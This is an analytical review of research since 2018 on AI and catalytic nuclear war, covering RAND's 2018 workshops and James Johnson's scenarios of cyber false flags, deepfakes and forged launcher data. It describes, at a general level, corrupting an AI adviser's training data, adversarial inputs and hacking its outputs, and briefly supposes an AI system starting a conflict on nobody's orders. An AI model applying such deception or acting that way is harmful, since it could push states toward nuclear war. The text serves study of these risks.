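# Research since 2018 on AI and catalytic nuclear war

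## What catalytic escalation means

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party starts or widens a conflict between two nuclear-armed states. Its extreme outcome is a catalytic nuclear war. The name comes from chemistry, where a small amount of a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. American strategists worried about the idea in the 1950s and then mostly stopped discussing it. Since 2018 a small group of researchers has returned to it, arguing that artificial intelligence and autonomous systems make such a war easier to provoke, though others think AI adds very little to the risk.

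In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states, B and C, are in a border crisis. Party A, a small armed group with no tie to either government, breaks into a military network in each country on the same night. In each, it disables part of the air-defence radar and leaves code that resembles the work of the other country's cyber command. Each government thinks the other is responsible and fears that the radar gap is meant to hide a worse attack. Rather than wait, B bombs C's missile bases. A's deception then hardly matters, because C has a real attack to retaliate against. If either state goes on to use a nuclear weapon, A has set off a catalytic nuclear war.

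James Johnson, a political scientist, calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack" in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). In a simpler version, A attacks only B and frames C. The mechanism still works with one victim, though C is probably in a better position to dissuade B from retaliating if it has not been attacked itself.

The third party can be a state, a group, a single person or, in principle, an AI system acting on nobody's orders. Johnson's article concentrates on terrorists, criminals and state proxies, while his shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point also includes states. A proxy is a third party in the strict sense only if its sponsor is someone other than B or C. A militia that B pays to harass C is part of their rivalry, and if its raid gets out of hand, that looks like ordinary escalation between B and C with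 one extra step. One of Johnson's own scenarios has a proxy of this sort.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Johnson takes his narrow definition from Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962). Under this definition, a third party actually attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames the wrong state and retaliates against it, and a chain of retaliation and counter-retaliation follows.

Johnson then broadens the definition. One extension, which he credits to a 1960 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, includes simulated attacks. A false alert is enough if it makes an attack look imminent and makes striking first look like the best or only option. The deceived state is trying to pre-empt an attack it expects, so no real attack need have occurred. The broadest version, which Johnson's article uses and traces to Kahn's *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), covers any process by which a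 third party uses its capabilities to intentionally draw nuclear rivals into a war, or to increase the scope or intensity of a situation.

The choice of definition matters most clearly in a real incident that Johnson presents as a modern form of the idea. In 2016 a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember Pakistan is a nuclear-armed state too. The Israeli defence ministry said the story was fictitious.

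The website's story about Israel and Pakistan does not meet the narrow definition, since nobody attacked and nobody retaliated. It was not a simulated attack either, because it reported a conditional threat and nothing in it made a strike look imminent. It may meet the broad definition, because an outsider's action raised tensions between two nuclear-armed states. But Johnson's wording requires intention in the part about causing a war and is unclear about whether the part about intensity requires it too, and he does not say what the website intended. Israel and Pakistan are also an odd pair to call "strategic rivals".

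No known event fits the narrow definition, which describes a terrible outcome. Many events fit the broad one, but most of them were probably mild. Counting incidents under the broad definition and then describing the consequences under the narrow one overstates the danger. It helps to use "catalytic escalation" for any third-party action that starts or widens a conflict between two nuclear-armed states, and "catalytic nuclear war" only for cases that end in nuclear use. The 2016 quarrel resembled catalytic escalation but was nowhere close to catalytic nuclear war.

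During the Cold War, the suspected third party was a state. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) recounts American strategists' fear that a "small" nuclear power, by which they meant China, would set the United States and the Soviet Union on each other and come out the least damaged of the three. Kobe analysed the idea using matrices that covered each country's suspicions, retaliation, casualties and potential gains. Kahn listed five ways war could start, in rough order of probability, and put catalytic war last, after accident, games of chicken, calculation and escalation. The main objection was that a small state could expect the superpowers to destroy it if its plot was discovered, and by the 1960s they plainly could. Better warning systems and better communication between Washington and Moscow eased the worry further. No catalytic nuclear war happened, which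 is equally consistent with would-be instigators having been deterred and with nobody having wanted to try. Hayes adds that the fear returned after the Soviet collapse, with new nuclear states and with terrorist groups that sought nuclear weapons.

### Deliberate for one party, mistaken for the others

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer define nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical, ending in the use of nuclear weapons. They distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation, as does most of the literature. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the American research organisation RAND, explains the differences.

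Escalation is deliberate when a state means to raise the intensity or scope of the fighting, whether to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or warn the enemy that worse could follow. It is inadvertent when a state acts on purpose without regarding the act as escalatory, but the enemy does. For example, B might bomb a radar in C to protect its own aircraft, without meaning to escalate, when C also relies on that radar to watch for nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation comes from error, malfunction or unauthorised action, as when a crew bombs the wrong target or strays over a border, or a commander loses control of his troops.

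The RAND study proposes deterring deliberate escalation, preventing inadvertent escalation by finding out and announcing where the thresholds lie, and limiting accidental escalation through training, discipline and rules of engagement. None of these remedies stops a catalytic attack. B can deter C perfectly and still come under what looks like an attack by C. Clear thresholds and disciplined forces do not help either, because C has crossed no threshold and its forces have done nothing.

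A catalytic war is deliberate escalation on A's part. Johnson nevertheless classes it as accidental nuclear war, which he defines as a nuclear confrontation without a "deliberate and properly informed decision" by the states that fight. In the invented case, B's decision was deliberate but not properly informed. Its leaders met, weighed the evidence and gave an order, their officers obeyed it, and no malfunction launched a weapon. Read literally, the RAND definition would make B's strike deliberate, because B fully intended to raise the level of violence. This is compatible with Johnson's definition, which also considers the belief behind the act. Johnson grants that the categories overlap, and his example is a false flag operation (one designed to look like someone else's work) against a state's nuclear command network that provokes a deliberate response. "Mistaken" is perhaps a better word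 than "accidental" for what B does, as long as it does not suggest that somebody pressed the wrong button.

Whether A intends the act is also a separate question from whether A intends a war. A criminal gang that breaks into a satellite operator to demand a ransom acts deliberately and doesn't want a war, yet B may read the outage as the start of an attack by C. The Cold War writers were thinking of a schemer who wanted the superpowers to fight. If the gang counts as well, the old objection about discovery is much weaker, because the threat of destruction restrains only those who know what they are risking.

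### NC3, launch on warning and strategic stability

Nuclear command and control (NC3, where the third C stands for communications) is the set of sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. It has to meet the "always-never" criteria: the weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order, and nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority. These demands can conflict. For example, giving submarine captains advance authority to fire makes the weapons more likely to be available when needed, but it also raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. A catalytic attack can give the system false information and leave the legitimate authority to order the launch, which need not violate either criterion. A state could therefore enter a catalytic war by mistake even if every safeguard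 against unauthorised launch was working.

Launch on warning is the posture of firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before it lands. A state adopts it because it fears losing its missiles on the ground, but the posture leaves less time to think. Johnson, relying on open sources, says that operators at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. Kahn argued against such haste in 1960 because radars give false alarms, and people were already talking about ones set off by geese and meteorites. He wrote that a commander may respond to an ambiguous warning by making his forces less vulnerable, but must wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. He also worried that the other side might mistake these precautions for preparations to attack and take precautions of its own.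 Those would seem to confirm the original alarm, and the cycle could continue until neither side could stop.

Launch on warning makes catalytic escalation easier for a third party to cause. The third party probably has to do real damage, or keep up a deception for hours or days, to provoke a state that is willing to absorb a first blow, but a convincing false alarm might be enough against a state that fires on warning. This is the strongest reason for including simulated attacks in the definition.

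Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or provoke each other. It depends heavily on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after the other's strongest attack. If that confidence is missing because missiles are exposed or the command network looks fragile, both sides have reason to fear pre-emption, and a small provocation by an outsider is more likely to cause escalation. Hayes doubts that the concept still applies in a world of many nuclear powers. The nine nuclear-armed states threaten one another unevenly and share few rules, and he expects a conflict to become less predictable as it draws in more of them.

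### The five links and the grades of evidence

Johnson writes that an assessment of catalytic risk has to cover both the likelihood that a third party can carry out a given attack and the likelihood that the resulting falsehood leads to escalation. That is right, but the second half packs several quite different events together, and the first half takes for granted that somebody wants to try. A catalytic nuclear war needs five links:

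1. Attempt. A third party decides to act, whether or not it wants a war.
2. Execution. The operation works: the intruder gets into the network, the forged video reaches its audience, the false track appears on the screen.
3. Belief. Leaders of at least one nuclear-armed state conclude that their rival has attacked or is about to.
4. Military response. They act on that belief with force or preparations for force, when they could have telephoned, protested or waited.
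5. Nuclear use. One side fires a nuclear weapon.

If any of the five links fails, the process ends short of nuclear war. Johnson's shorter article mentions two ways belief could fail: software might expose the forgery, or the accused state might persuade its rival through a back channel that the story is false. Under launch on warning, the last two links can become one, since the first military response may itself be nuclear. The links are also not independent. A crisis makes leaders readier to assume the worst about their rival, shortens the time for checking and puts forces on alert, which makes belief, response and nuclear use all more likely.

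The evidence for each link comes in four grades: observed in real events, tested in an experiment or game, inferred from known facts, or only imagined in a scenario. In Johnson's article, the warning about nuclear-armed submarines is inferred. The boats have no meaningful connection to the internet, but their missiles and launch controls depend on networked computers, and malware could get in during construction or when a boat is in port for software updates. His four scenarios, in which non-state actors or hired hackers draw two nuclear powers into a conflict, are imagined, and he labels them fictional. He reports no test of his own and ends by asking for wargames to find out whether the pressures he describes change people's decisions.

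The 2016 story belongs to the observed grade for only part of the chain. Somebody published a fabrication, so execution succeeded, and a defence minister publicly answered it as if it were true, which is at least a sign of belief. Johnson's account leaves the motives open, so it is unclear whether this was a serious attempt. Its only evidence on the military response is a tweet, which is little help in judging what Pakistan's generals would have done with the same story during a war scare.

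## RAND's 2018 study of AI and nuclear war

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) concluded that AI could make nuclear war more likely by 2040, even if no computer ever controls a weapon. It could do so mainly by making states doubt that their missiles would survive an attack. Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer, wrote the study at RAND three years before Johnson's article on catalytic war. They considered rivals who frighten and deceive each other, with no outsider involved. But a state frightened in this way is probably also easier for an outsider to provoke.

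### Three workshops about 2040

Much of the study reports what people said at three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people came to the first, in Santa Monica, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that the politics of 2040 would be easier to foresee than its AI, so they started from four political futures:

- New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead over the United States by the early 2030s.
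- China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches the American and Russian ones.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons against an invading Indian force, and India withdraws.
- A collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

Participants filled in each country's weapons, sensors and command systems, then looked for where a nuclear state might want to use AI. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a standoff less stable, though they also suggested that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. All four futures they discussed involve worsening conflicts, which may have biased the discussion towards the dangers.

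The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could find and target the forces a state keeps for retaliation. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that fool another. The group thought machine learning was so easy to fool that states could use similar tricks to hide their launchers.

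Fifteen people attended the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. They were there to propose responses to the problems the first two workshops had raised. To protect missiles from an AI tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on the fakery that had divided the second workshop, possibly because most didn't know the technical details. Most also doubted that arms control could apply to AI itself, and many thought it would be impossible or require something as extreme as interning AI researchers.

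### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Participants described four paths for AI. Progress might level off, continue in small steps, jump suddenly to a higher but still limited level, or lead to a superintelligence that far exceeds human abilities. Geist and Lohn spent little time on the two extremes. They thought stalled progress would leave nuclear security much as it was, and a superintelligence would either save or destroy humanity, with or without nuclear weapons. The two middle paths lead to roughly the same outcome by 2040, with machines that outperform people at many tasks but still make mistakes.

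Geist and Lohn sorted opinions about what would follow into three camps.

| Camp | If AI stalls | If AI improves but still makes mistakes | If superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | They think this likely | Nuclear problems are too complex, and the data too thin, for AI to change much | Unlikely to happen, but probably safer than humans |
| Alarmists | They think this unlikely | Systems that barely work would alarm rivals and could fail in use | Bound to happen eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
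| Subversionists | They are neutral | Opponents could make AI fail, with disastrous or reassuring results | Hard to trick and hard to control |

The Complacents tended to think about technology more than strategy. They argued that even in 2040 an AI would lack the data to track missiles reliably and would be unable to tell real launchers from decoys. They also thought that judging an escalating crisis requires so many kinds of knowledge that a machine better at it than people would be better than people at everything.

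Some Alarmists had worked on earlier algorithms for related tasks and found them inept and unable to account for the emotional and ethical sides of a decision. Some in this camp would keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions entirely. The Subversionists started from experiments in which small manipulations caused large errors in machine-learning systems. Such manipulation could make war less likely if a state is confident that it can hide its missiles from a rival's AI, or more likely if a state thinks it can stop the rival's AI from noticing a first strike.

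The Complacents and Alarmists disagree less than their names suggest. Even if a tracking system never works, as the Complacents expect, it could still frighten a rival into doing something dangerous. The study's first detailed case is about this possibility.

### Tracking mobile missile launchers

Several nuclear states, including Russia and China, put missiles on road or rail vehicles to make them harder to find and destroy. AI might help an attacker locate these launchers by combining satellite images, radar and other data. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model of sensors, image processing, weapon speed and blast radius to estimate what else an attacker would need after finding a launcher.

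The launcher is hard to hit because it keeps moving while the weapon is in the air. At, say, 40 kilometres an hour, it could be almost seven kilometres away after ten minutes, so the attacker has to cover everywhere it might have gone. That area grows with the square of the flight time, so halving the flight time cuts the area to a quarter.

With a flight time of ten minutes, it takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could also be enough. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. Covering 100 launchers at the ten-minute flight time would take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, assuming the attacker has located all 100 at the same moment.

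Better AI does not shorten a missile's flight. It could help a weapon correct its course in flight, but Geist and Lohn thought the guidance would have to be extremely sophisticated to save the attacker many warheads. The worst threat is therefore good tracking combined with weapons based near the launchers. Even then, the chance to strike would last only minutes, which would push the attacker to act quickly. The defender, seeing hostile forces gather around its borders, might use its missiles before it lost them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Inspectors could probably check that more easily than software.

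Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still thinks the attack would be very hard to carry out. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, send their locations to its weapons and hit them all before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. He adds that the risk would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expect.

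### Why a system that doesn't work can still be dangerous

Suppose country A builds a network to track country B's launchers. B can see some of A's satellites and drones but cannot test how well A's software combines the data they collect. A may not want to reassure B either, because B's fear gives A leverage in a crisis. If B assumes the worst, it can build more missiles, adopt launch on warning, or strike first. Any of these makes war more likely, even if A's network never finds a launcher.

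Geist and Lohn add that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works. They don't fully explain why, but they seem to reason that a nearly effective system would frighten B while B still has missiles to fire. A useless system wouldn't frighten anyone, and an obviously effective one might make B give in without a fight. A might also overrate its own system, attack, and leave B with enough missiles to retaliate. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), a republished article about the study, Geist says that people who think they will lose if they hesitate could have "itchier trigger fingers".

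The best evidence for the argument comes from Russia. Around 2000, Russia planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, a decision Geist and Lohn link to fears that the United States could find the mobile missiles. An attacker can hit silos easily, so Russia would be under pressure to fire the Sarmats while an attack was still under way. Russia also began developing Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to get past American defences.

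Although the weapons programmes have been observed, Russia's motive for them is inferred, and Geist and Lohn write only that Russian anxieties "seem" to have had this effect. Those anxieties also concerned American precision weapons and missile defences, so AI was at most part of the cause. The Russian case supports the claim that fear changes what a state builds and how it plans to use it, but is much weaker support for the claim that fear would make a state strike first.

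Geist has since argued that the threat to launchers is less serious than many analysts think. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) gives two reasons why more sensors will not show commanders the complete picture. Some data will be wrong or planted by the enemy, and deciding what to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. More data also requires more computing, possibly more than anyone could finish in time to use the results. Lin notes that this second reason applies to the worst case, and that an approximate answer to an easier problem might be good enough.

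According to Lin, the most important objection in the book is that B would take countermeasures. It could deploy decoys and jam sensors, and it can test these measures against its own forces, which it knows better than A does. Geist thinks AI would help the hider most. He calls this kind of deception "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review that shares the book's title, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as systems that combine deepfakes, false signals and tricks against radar.

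This answers the 2018 argument only if B trusts its own countermeasures. B knows its launchers well but doesn't know A's software, and a nervous government might not rely on decoys to protect its whole deterrent. The fear is probably most dangerous in states that already doubt they could retaliate. Similarly, Horowitz expects the states most worried about losing their missiles to take the greatest risks in their own use of AI, and he mentions North Korea and perhaps Pakistan.

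### An AI adviser in a nuclear crisis

In the second case, an AI advises leaders on whether to escalate. Geist and Lohn thought governments were unlikely to connect AI directly to launchers, but leaders already use simulations and data analysis to make decisions, and an AI adviser they trusted could influence a launch without controlling the launchers.

The study based its forecast on AI's progress in games. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, had recently beaten the world champion at Go, and DeepMind was working on StarCraft, a computer war game with logistics and a much wider range of moves than Go. According to the study, an AI might play parts of a military wargame better than any human by 2040, and commanders who had watched it do so would probably value its advice at least as highly as a human adviser's. Some workshop participants were sure that people would never let a computer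 influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine getting used to it, and the disagreement seemed to be generational.

That trust might not be justified. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so the AI would have to learn from simulations and exercises, though human advisers have the same problem. Unlike a navigation app, the AI would also have an enemy who wants it to fail.

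Geist and Lohn describe three broad ways for an enemy to mislead an AI adviser. The enemy could break into the computers and change the data going in or the advice coming out. It could corrupt the AI's training data, perhaps just by behaving in ways that set a false precedent. Or it could feed misleading information to a finished system, which does not require access to the system. Researchers had already made an image-recognition program give whatever answer they chose by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. The inputs to a nuclear system, though, might include troop movements and official statements, so the enemy might have to move forces in a certain pattern or make announcements in a certain order.

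In the launcher case, the trouble starts when a rival overrates the machine. In the adviser case, it is worse for the owner to overrate it than for the rival to. The rival can still make a mistake, for example by attacking because it believes it has found a pattern of launches that the adviser would consider harmless.

### How AI could make war less likely

Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI enabled a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Later, a well-tested system might make fewer mistakes than people. More reliable early warning would be the clearest benefit, especially for states that launch on warning. Horowitz adds that faster detection of a real launch could give leaders more time to think.

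Better intelligence could also make surprise attacks harder to prepare in secret. A nuclear power might then protect its allies with fewer weapons, which would reassure its rivals. Geist and Lohn say this depends on every side having equivalent access to the intelligence, rivals having genuinely benign intentions, and officials having well-founded confidence in the system. Rivals who met all these conditions would already be fairly safe. An aggressor who trusts the predictions might also try something that uncertainty would have deterred.

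Geist and Lohn's most optimistic idea is for a state to give its rival a copy of the AI that advises it on escalation. The rival could see what would provoke a response and would be less likely to miscalculate. But it could also go just short of that point, or practise fooling the AI. Geist and Lohn reply that a state should assume its enemy will get the algorithm anyway, and should only use one that would remain secure if that happened.

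### What the study can support

The study's launcher figures are inferred from a model and rest on unpublished RAND research, whose assumptions outsiders can't check. The adviser case is imagined, although published experiments support the methods of deception it describes. The rest of the study's evidence is mostly opinion.

Geist and Lohn give no probabilities and do not report how many participants belonged to each camp. They also don't say whether anyone attended more than one workshop, so the total attendance of 50 may count some people more than once. The third workshop built on the first two, so its results don't independently confirm theirs. Geist and Lohn warn that Complacents may have been underrepresented, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

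The study's headline finding was that participants agreed AI has "significant potential" to undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040. A Complacent could agree that sufficiently advanced AI would be dangerous and still think it very unlikely to exist by then. The World Economic Forum article reports that many of the AI experts doubted the technology would be ready to play a significant role in nuclear decisions by 2040. The finding is therefore better read as a list of things that might go wrong than as a forecast. Horowitz wrote eight years after the study that there was still too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. In 2020, RAND published a wargame on thinking machines and deterrence, which at least recorded how people behaved when they had to make decisions.

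### Predictions that events have overtaken

Some of the study's expectations about AI progress now look too low. DeepMind's StarCraft program reached the game's top league in 2019, a year after the study's publication. A few workshop participants had thought progress might level off once the techniques of 2017 matured, but it had not done so by 2026.

The adviser can now also be a large language model, a general-purpose system that nobody designed for strategy and that Geist and Lohn did not describe. In April 2018, they wrote in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that machines fit to help navigate a nuclear conflict were "still far off", but researchers have since given language models that role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* discusses a King's College study in which such a model decides whether a country should acquire nuclear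 weapons or launch a full strike. This work only partly supersedes the 2018 view, because Lohn and Geist were asking when a machine would be reliable, and a model can act as a strategist without being a good one. But an official can now consult an AI in a crisis even if no government has decided to build a nuclear adviser, so the question of misplaced trust is more urgent than a date of 2040 suggests.

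Geist and Lohn were probably wrong to set superintelligence aside. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the prospect of a rival building superintelligent AI could create openings for a preventive strike. By Geist and Lohn's own reasoning, a state would only have to believe that its rival was close to superintelligence for this to happen.

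Their expectation that humans would keep control of launch decisions has held up better. Horowitz notes that France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

### What later writers on catalytic war could use

Geist and Lohn never mention catalytic war, and none of their examples involves a third party setting two rivals against each other. The deceiver is always an adversary of the state it deceives and acts for its own advantage. Geist and Lohn come closest to the idea when they discuss a world with nine nuclear powers. The United States is interested in tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and Russia and China fear that the same technology will eventually threaten theirs. A programme aimed at one country therefore worsens relations with two others. But nobody intends that result, and the United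 States is already a rival of both.

The study is still useful for parts of the catalytic argument. If an attacker can mislead an AI without access to it, a third party could in principle do so too, which is relevant to the execution link. Horowitz makes this explicit in one sentence, listing third parties among those who might hack or spoof early-warning algorithms. The study's argument about fear is relevant to belief and military response, because it explains how a rival's AI could push a state towards launch on warning.

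The technical examples fit catalytic war less well. Geist and Lohn's deceivers want to hide something real, such as a launcher or a missile already in flight, while a catalytic attacker may want to make a state see an attack that isn't happening. The study's only example of a phantom attack is a false alarm caused by a Soviet malfunction in 1983. A small group also can't move another country's troops to mislead an AI, though it might forge reports that the troops had moved.

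In both cases the threatened state knows who its opponent is, and its mistakes are about what that opponent can do or is doing. The workshops did not examine how easily a state could blame the wrong attacker, or why an outsider would want to start a catalytic war. Johnson later argued that, for a non-state group, starting one was becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or making a "dirty bomb".

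## James Johnson's argument for AI-enabled catalytic war

In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Johnson argues that AI makes it easier for a terrorist group to deceive one nuclear-armed state into attacking another. In his view, a group that wants a nuclear catastrophe therefore no longer needs a bomb to start a nuclear war. Experts think a group that tried to steal enriched uranium or plutonium and build a bomb would be extremely unlikely to succeed.

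He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A third party can start a nuclear war without owning a nuclear weapon, if it can convince a nuclear-armed state that a rival has attacked or is about to.
2. AI, together with hacking tools and drones, makes this kind of deception cheaper and puts it within reach of more people.
3. A government in a crisis is likely to believe the deception and act before checking it properly.
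4. Some non-state groups would want to do this, and the risk of their own destruction would not put them off.

Therefore, for such a group, deception is becoming a more accessible and plausible option than a bomb.

Johnson takes this comparison from Jason Fritz's 2009 study for the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament. Fritz warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into a command system, and perhaps even launch a weapon, than to build or acquire one. Johnson thinks a non-state group is highly unlikely to steal a submarine's launch codes and use them. He worries more about false information, which would let a group mislead the people who control the weapons.

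The conclusion is weaker than it first sounds, because if the bomb route is extremely unlikely to work, deception can be more plausible and still be very unlikely. A group that fools a government also still needs that government to attack another state, and then needs one of the two states to use a nuclear weapon, whereas a group that explodes a bomb has already caused its catastrophe.

The fourth premise has the least support. Johnson answers the Cold War objection that the instigator would be destroyed if discovered by asking whether this would matter to terrorists with an "apocalyptic" view of the world. He says his article is about such groups' means and leaves their motives to others. He admits in a note that his scenarios need further assumptions about what anyone would hope to gain.

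### Four conditions that make deception more dangerous

Most of the article is about the third premise. Johnson describes four conditions that could lead a government to believe a deception and act on it, and he expects AI to make all of them worse. These conditions arise partly because people tend to read ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already believe, and because they rely on quick, intuitive judgements under pressure.

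Johnson uses "information complexity" to mean that nuclear command systems collect more data, from more kinds of source, than officials can check. The US Navy, for instance, has reported that its sensors overwhelm it with data. This could lead to bad decisions. Officials may depend on a system that an intruder has corrupted, or they may think striking first is safer than waiting because they don't know what a rival's weapons can do. Complicated systems also produce errors, and more data gives a frightened official more chances to see a pattern in unrelated events. Johnson suggests that this happened during the Suez crisis of 1956, when a tendency to connect unrelated and even unconfirmed events may have added to the anxiety. But more data could also help a government, since one of its own satellite images might disprove a forgery.

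When NC3 is automated, officers who trust a warning system too much may accept its output without checking it or understanding its limits, especially if launch on warning leaves them only minutes. Johnson mentions VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that was supposed to warn leaders of a surprise American nuclear attack. Its input data was often biased, and its results made the Kremlin more afraid of a first strike. Johnson doesn't suggest that an outsider tampered with VRYAN, but the case shows why one might want to, since someone who could feed false data to a trusted system would not have to persuade the leaders directly.

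Johnson expects automation to appeal most to authoritarian states that doubt their missiles or command networks would survive an attack, and he names North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China. He also grants that, because modern command systems have many back-ups, one technical fault is less threatening than several at once. A third party would therefore probably have to fool more than one system or rely on other things going wrong.

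Johnson's manuscript uses "Type II error" for both false alarms and failures by a system or its operators to notice a real attack. Automation bias could make either mistake harder to catch. But only a false alarm helps someone who wants to start a war by deception, so evidence that automated systems miss attacks gives little support to the catalytic argument.

Disinformation can give a leader false evidence or lead the public to demand retaliation. Johnson cites research suggesting that people's existing beliefs, more than their gullibility, determine whether they accept a fake. A video that experts can easily debunk might therefore still convince an audience that already expects the worst. His real examples include fake mobile and social media alerts that ordered American military personnel to leave South Korea in 2017. In 2019, thieves used voice-mimicking software to imitate a British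 energy executive, in what Johnson calls the first reported AI-enabled theft.

These cases are good evidence that deceptions can reach their targets, and the theft is good evidence that someone believed one. Johnson doesn't report a military response in any of them. He also doesn't mention AI in the Korean case, or in the false 2016 story that led Pakistan's defence minister to issue a nuclear warning to Israel, which counts against the idea that AI is necessary. But since an ordinary false article was enough to get the minister's attention, a better and more persistent fake might achieve more. Johnson expects AI to help small groups run many fake accounts, which would at least make fakes more persistent.

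Nuclear multipolarity, the existence of several nuclear rivalries at once, has little direct connection with AI. Johnson argues that more nuclear powers create more uncertainty about what each will do, and that many of today's rivals have weak arrangements for calming crises. After an attack, leaders would face public pressure to blame someone quickly and retaliate. In an authoritarian state, intelligence officers might be too afraid of their leader to contradict him. Multipolarity gives a third party more pairs of rivals to choose from, but it also gives a victim more suspects, which could make a careful government less sure whom to blame. Johnson left the multipolarity condition out of his shorter article for the Modern War Institute.

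### The four scenarios

Johnson illustrates the argument with four fictional scenarios. They assume that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis or a period of tension, that one side knows things the other doesn't ("information asymmetry"), and that the operation is technically feasible now or will be soon.

The assumed crisis makes belief and a military response more likely even before the third party acts. The assumption of feasibility takes much of the execution link for granted, including the disputed claim that outsiders can deceive military sensors. The scenarios therefore describe what might happen if a capable group acted during a crisis, but not how often that would occur.

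In Johnson's cyber false-flag scenario, a non-state group carries out a double-sided attack that makes States B and C blame each other, and B strikes first. Johnson argues that they could be misled because leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about a rival and may not attribute the attack carefully enough. He says the operation would need less technical expertise than a nuclear weapons programme, though the group would still have to gather intelligence and work in secret. The scenario simply assumes that nobody traces the attack to the group.

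In the next scenario, a third party floods social media and open-source intelligence sites with false satellite images, 3D models and location data that appear to show State A moving its mobile nuclear launchers. State B can't verify the information, comes under public pressure and escalates. In the Modern War Institute version, the pressure comes from B's military command, and B launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson presents this as an attack on early-warning systems, but the third party never interferes with one. B's leaders see false material on public websites, and B presumably has satellites or other intelligence of its own. Failing to verify the information also doesn't mean B would believe it strongly enough to go to war.

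In the drone scenario, an insurgent proxy of State A flies a swarm of small autonomous drones over State B on a secret reconnaissance mission. B thinks the technology is too advanced for a group without state support, so it blames A and sees the flight as preparation for an attack. Because the group is A's proxy, B is at least partly right about who is responsible, but it may be wrong about what A intends. Johnson adds that A chooses such drones because they are cheap and seem controllable, and must then decide whether to respond if B attacks the swarm.

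It is therefore doubtful that the drone scenario includes a third party. If A ordered the flight, this is inadvertent escalation between two rivals. The proxy would more plausibly count as a separate actor if it acted without A's permission, but Johnson doesn't say that it did. The scenario plausibly describes how drones could make a crisis worse, but it adds little to the case that an outsider could start a war. Johnson left it out of the shorter article.

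In the deepfake scenario, the instigator is more clearly an outsider. State A hires hackers to make a fake video of State B's commanders planning a first strike on State C. The hackers leak it into C's AI-assisted intelligence system, C escalates, and B escalates too because it fears an attack on its leadership. Johnson introduces the scenarios as examples of what non-state actors could do, but the instigator here is a state. The Cold War objection therefore applies again, because State A has a government and territory to lose if B and C discover the plot.

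The table shows which links Johnson gives a reason for and which he assumes. He has not necessarily tested the links marked "argued".

| Scenario | Attempt | Execution | Belief | Military response | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber false flag | Assumed | Partly argued | Argued | Assumed | Assumed |
| Fabricated missile movements | Assumed | Partly argued | Argued | Argued | Not reached |
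| Proxy's drone swarm | Argued, but only as reconnaissance | Assumed | Argued | Partly argued | Not reached |
| Deepfake | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Argued for B, assumed for C | Left vague |

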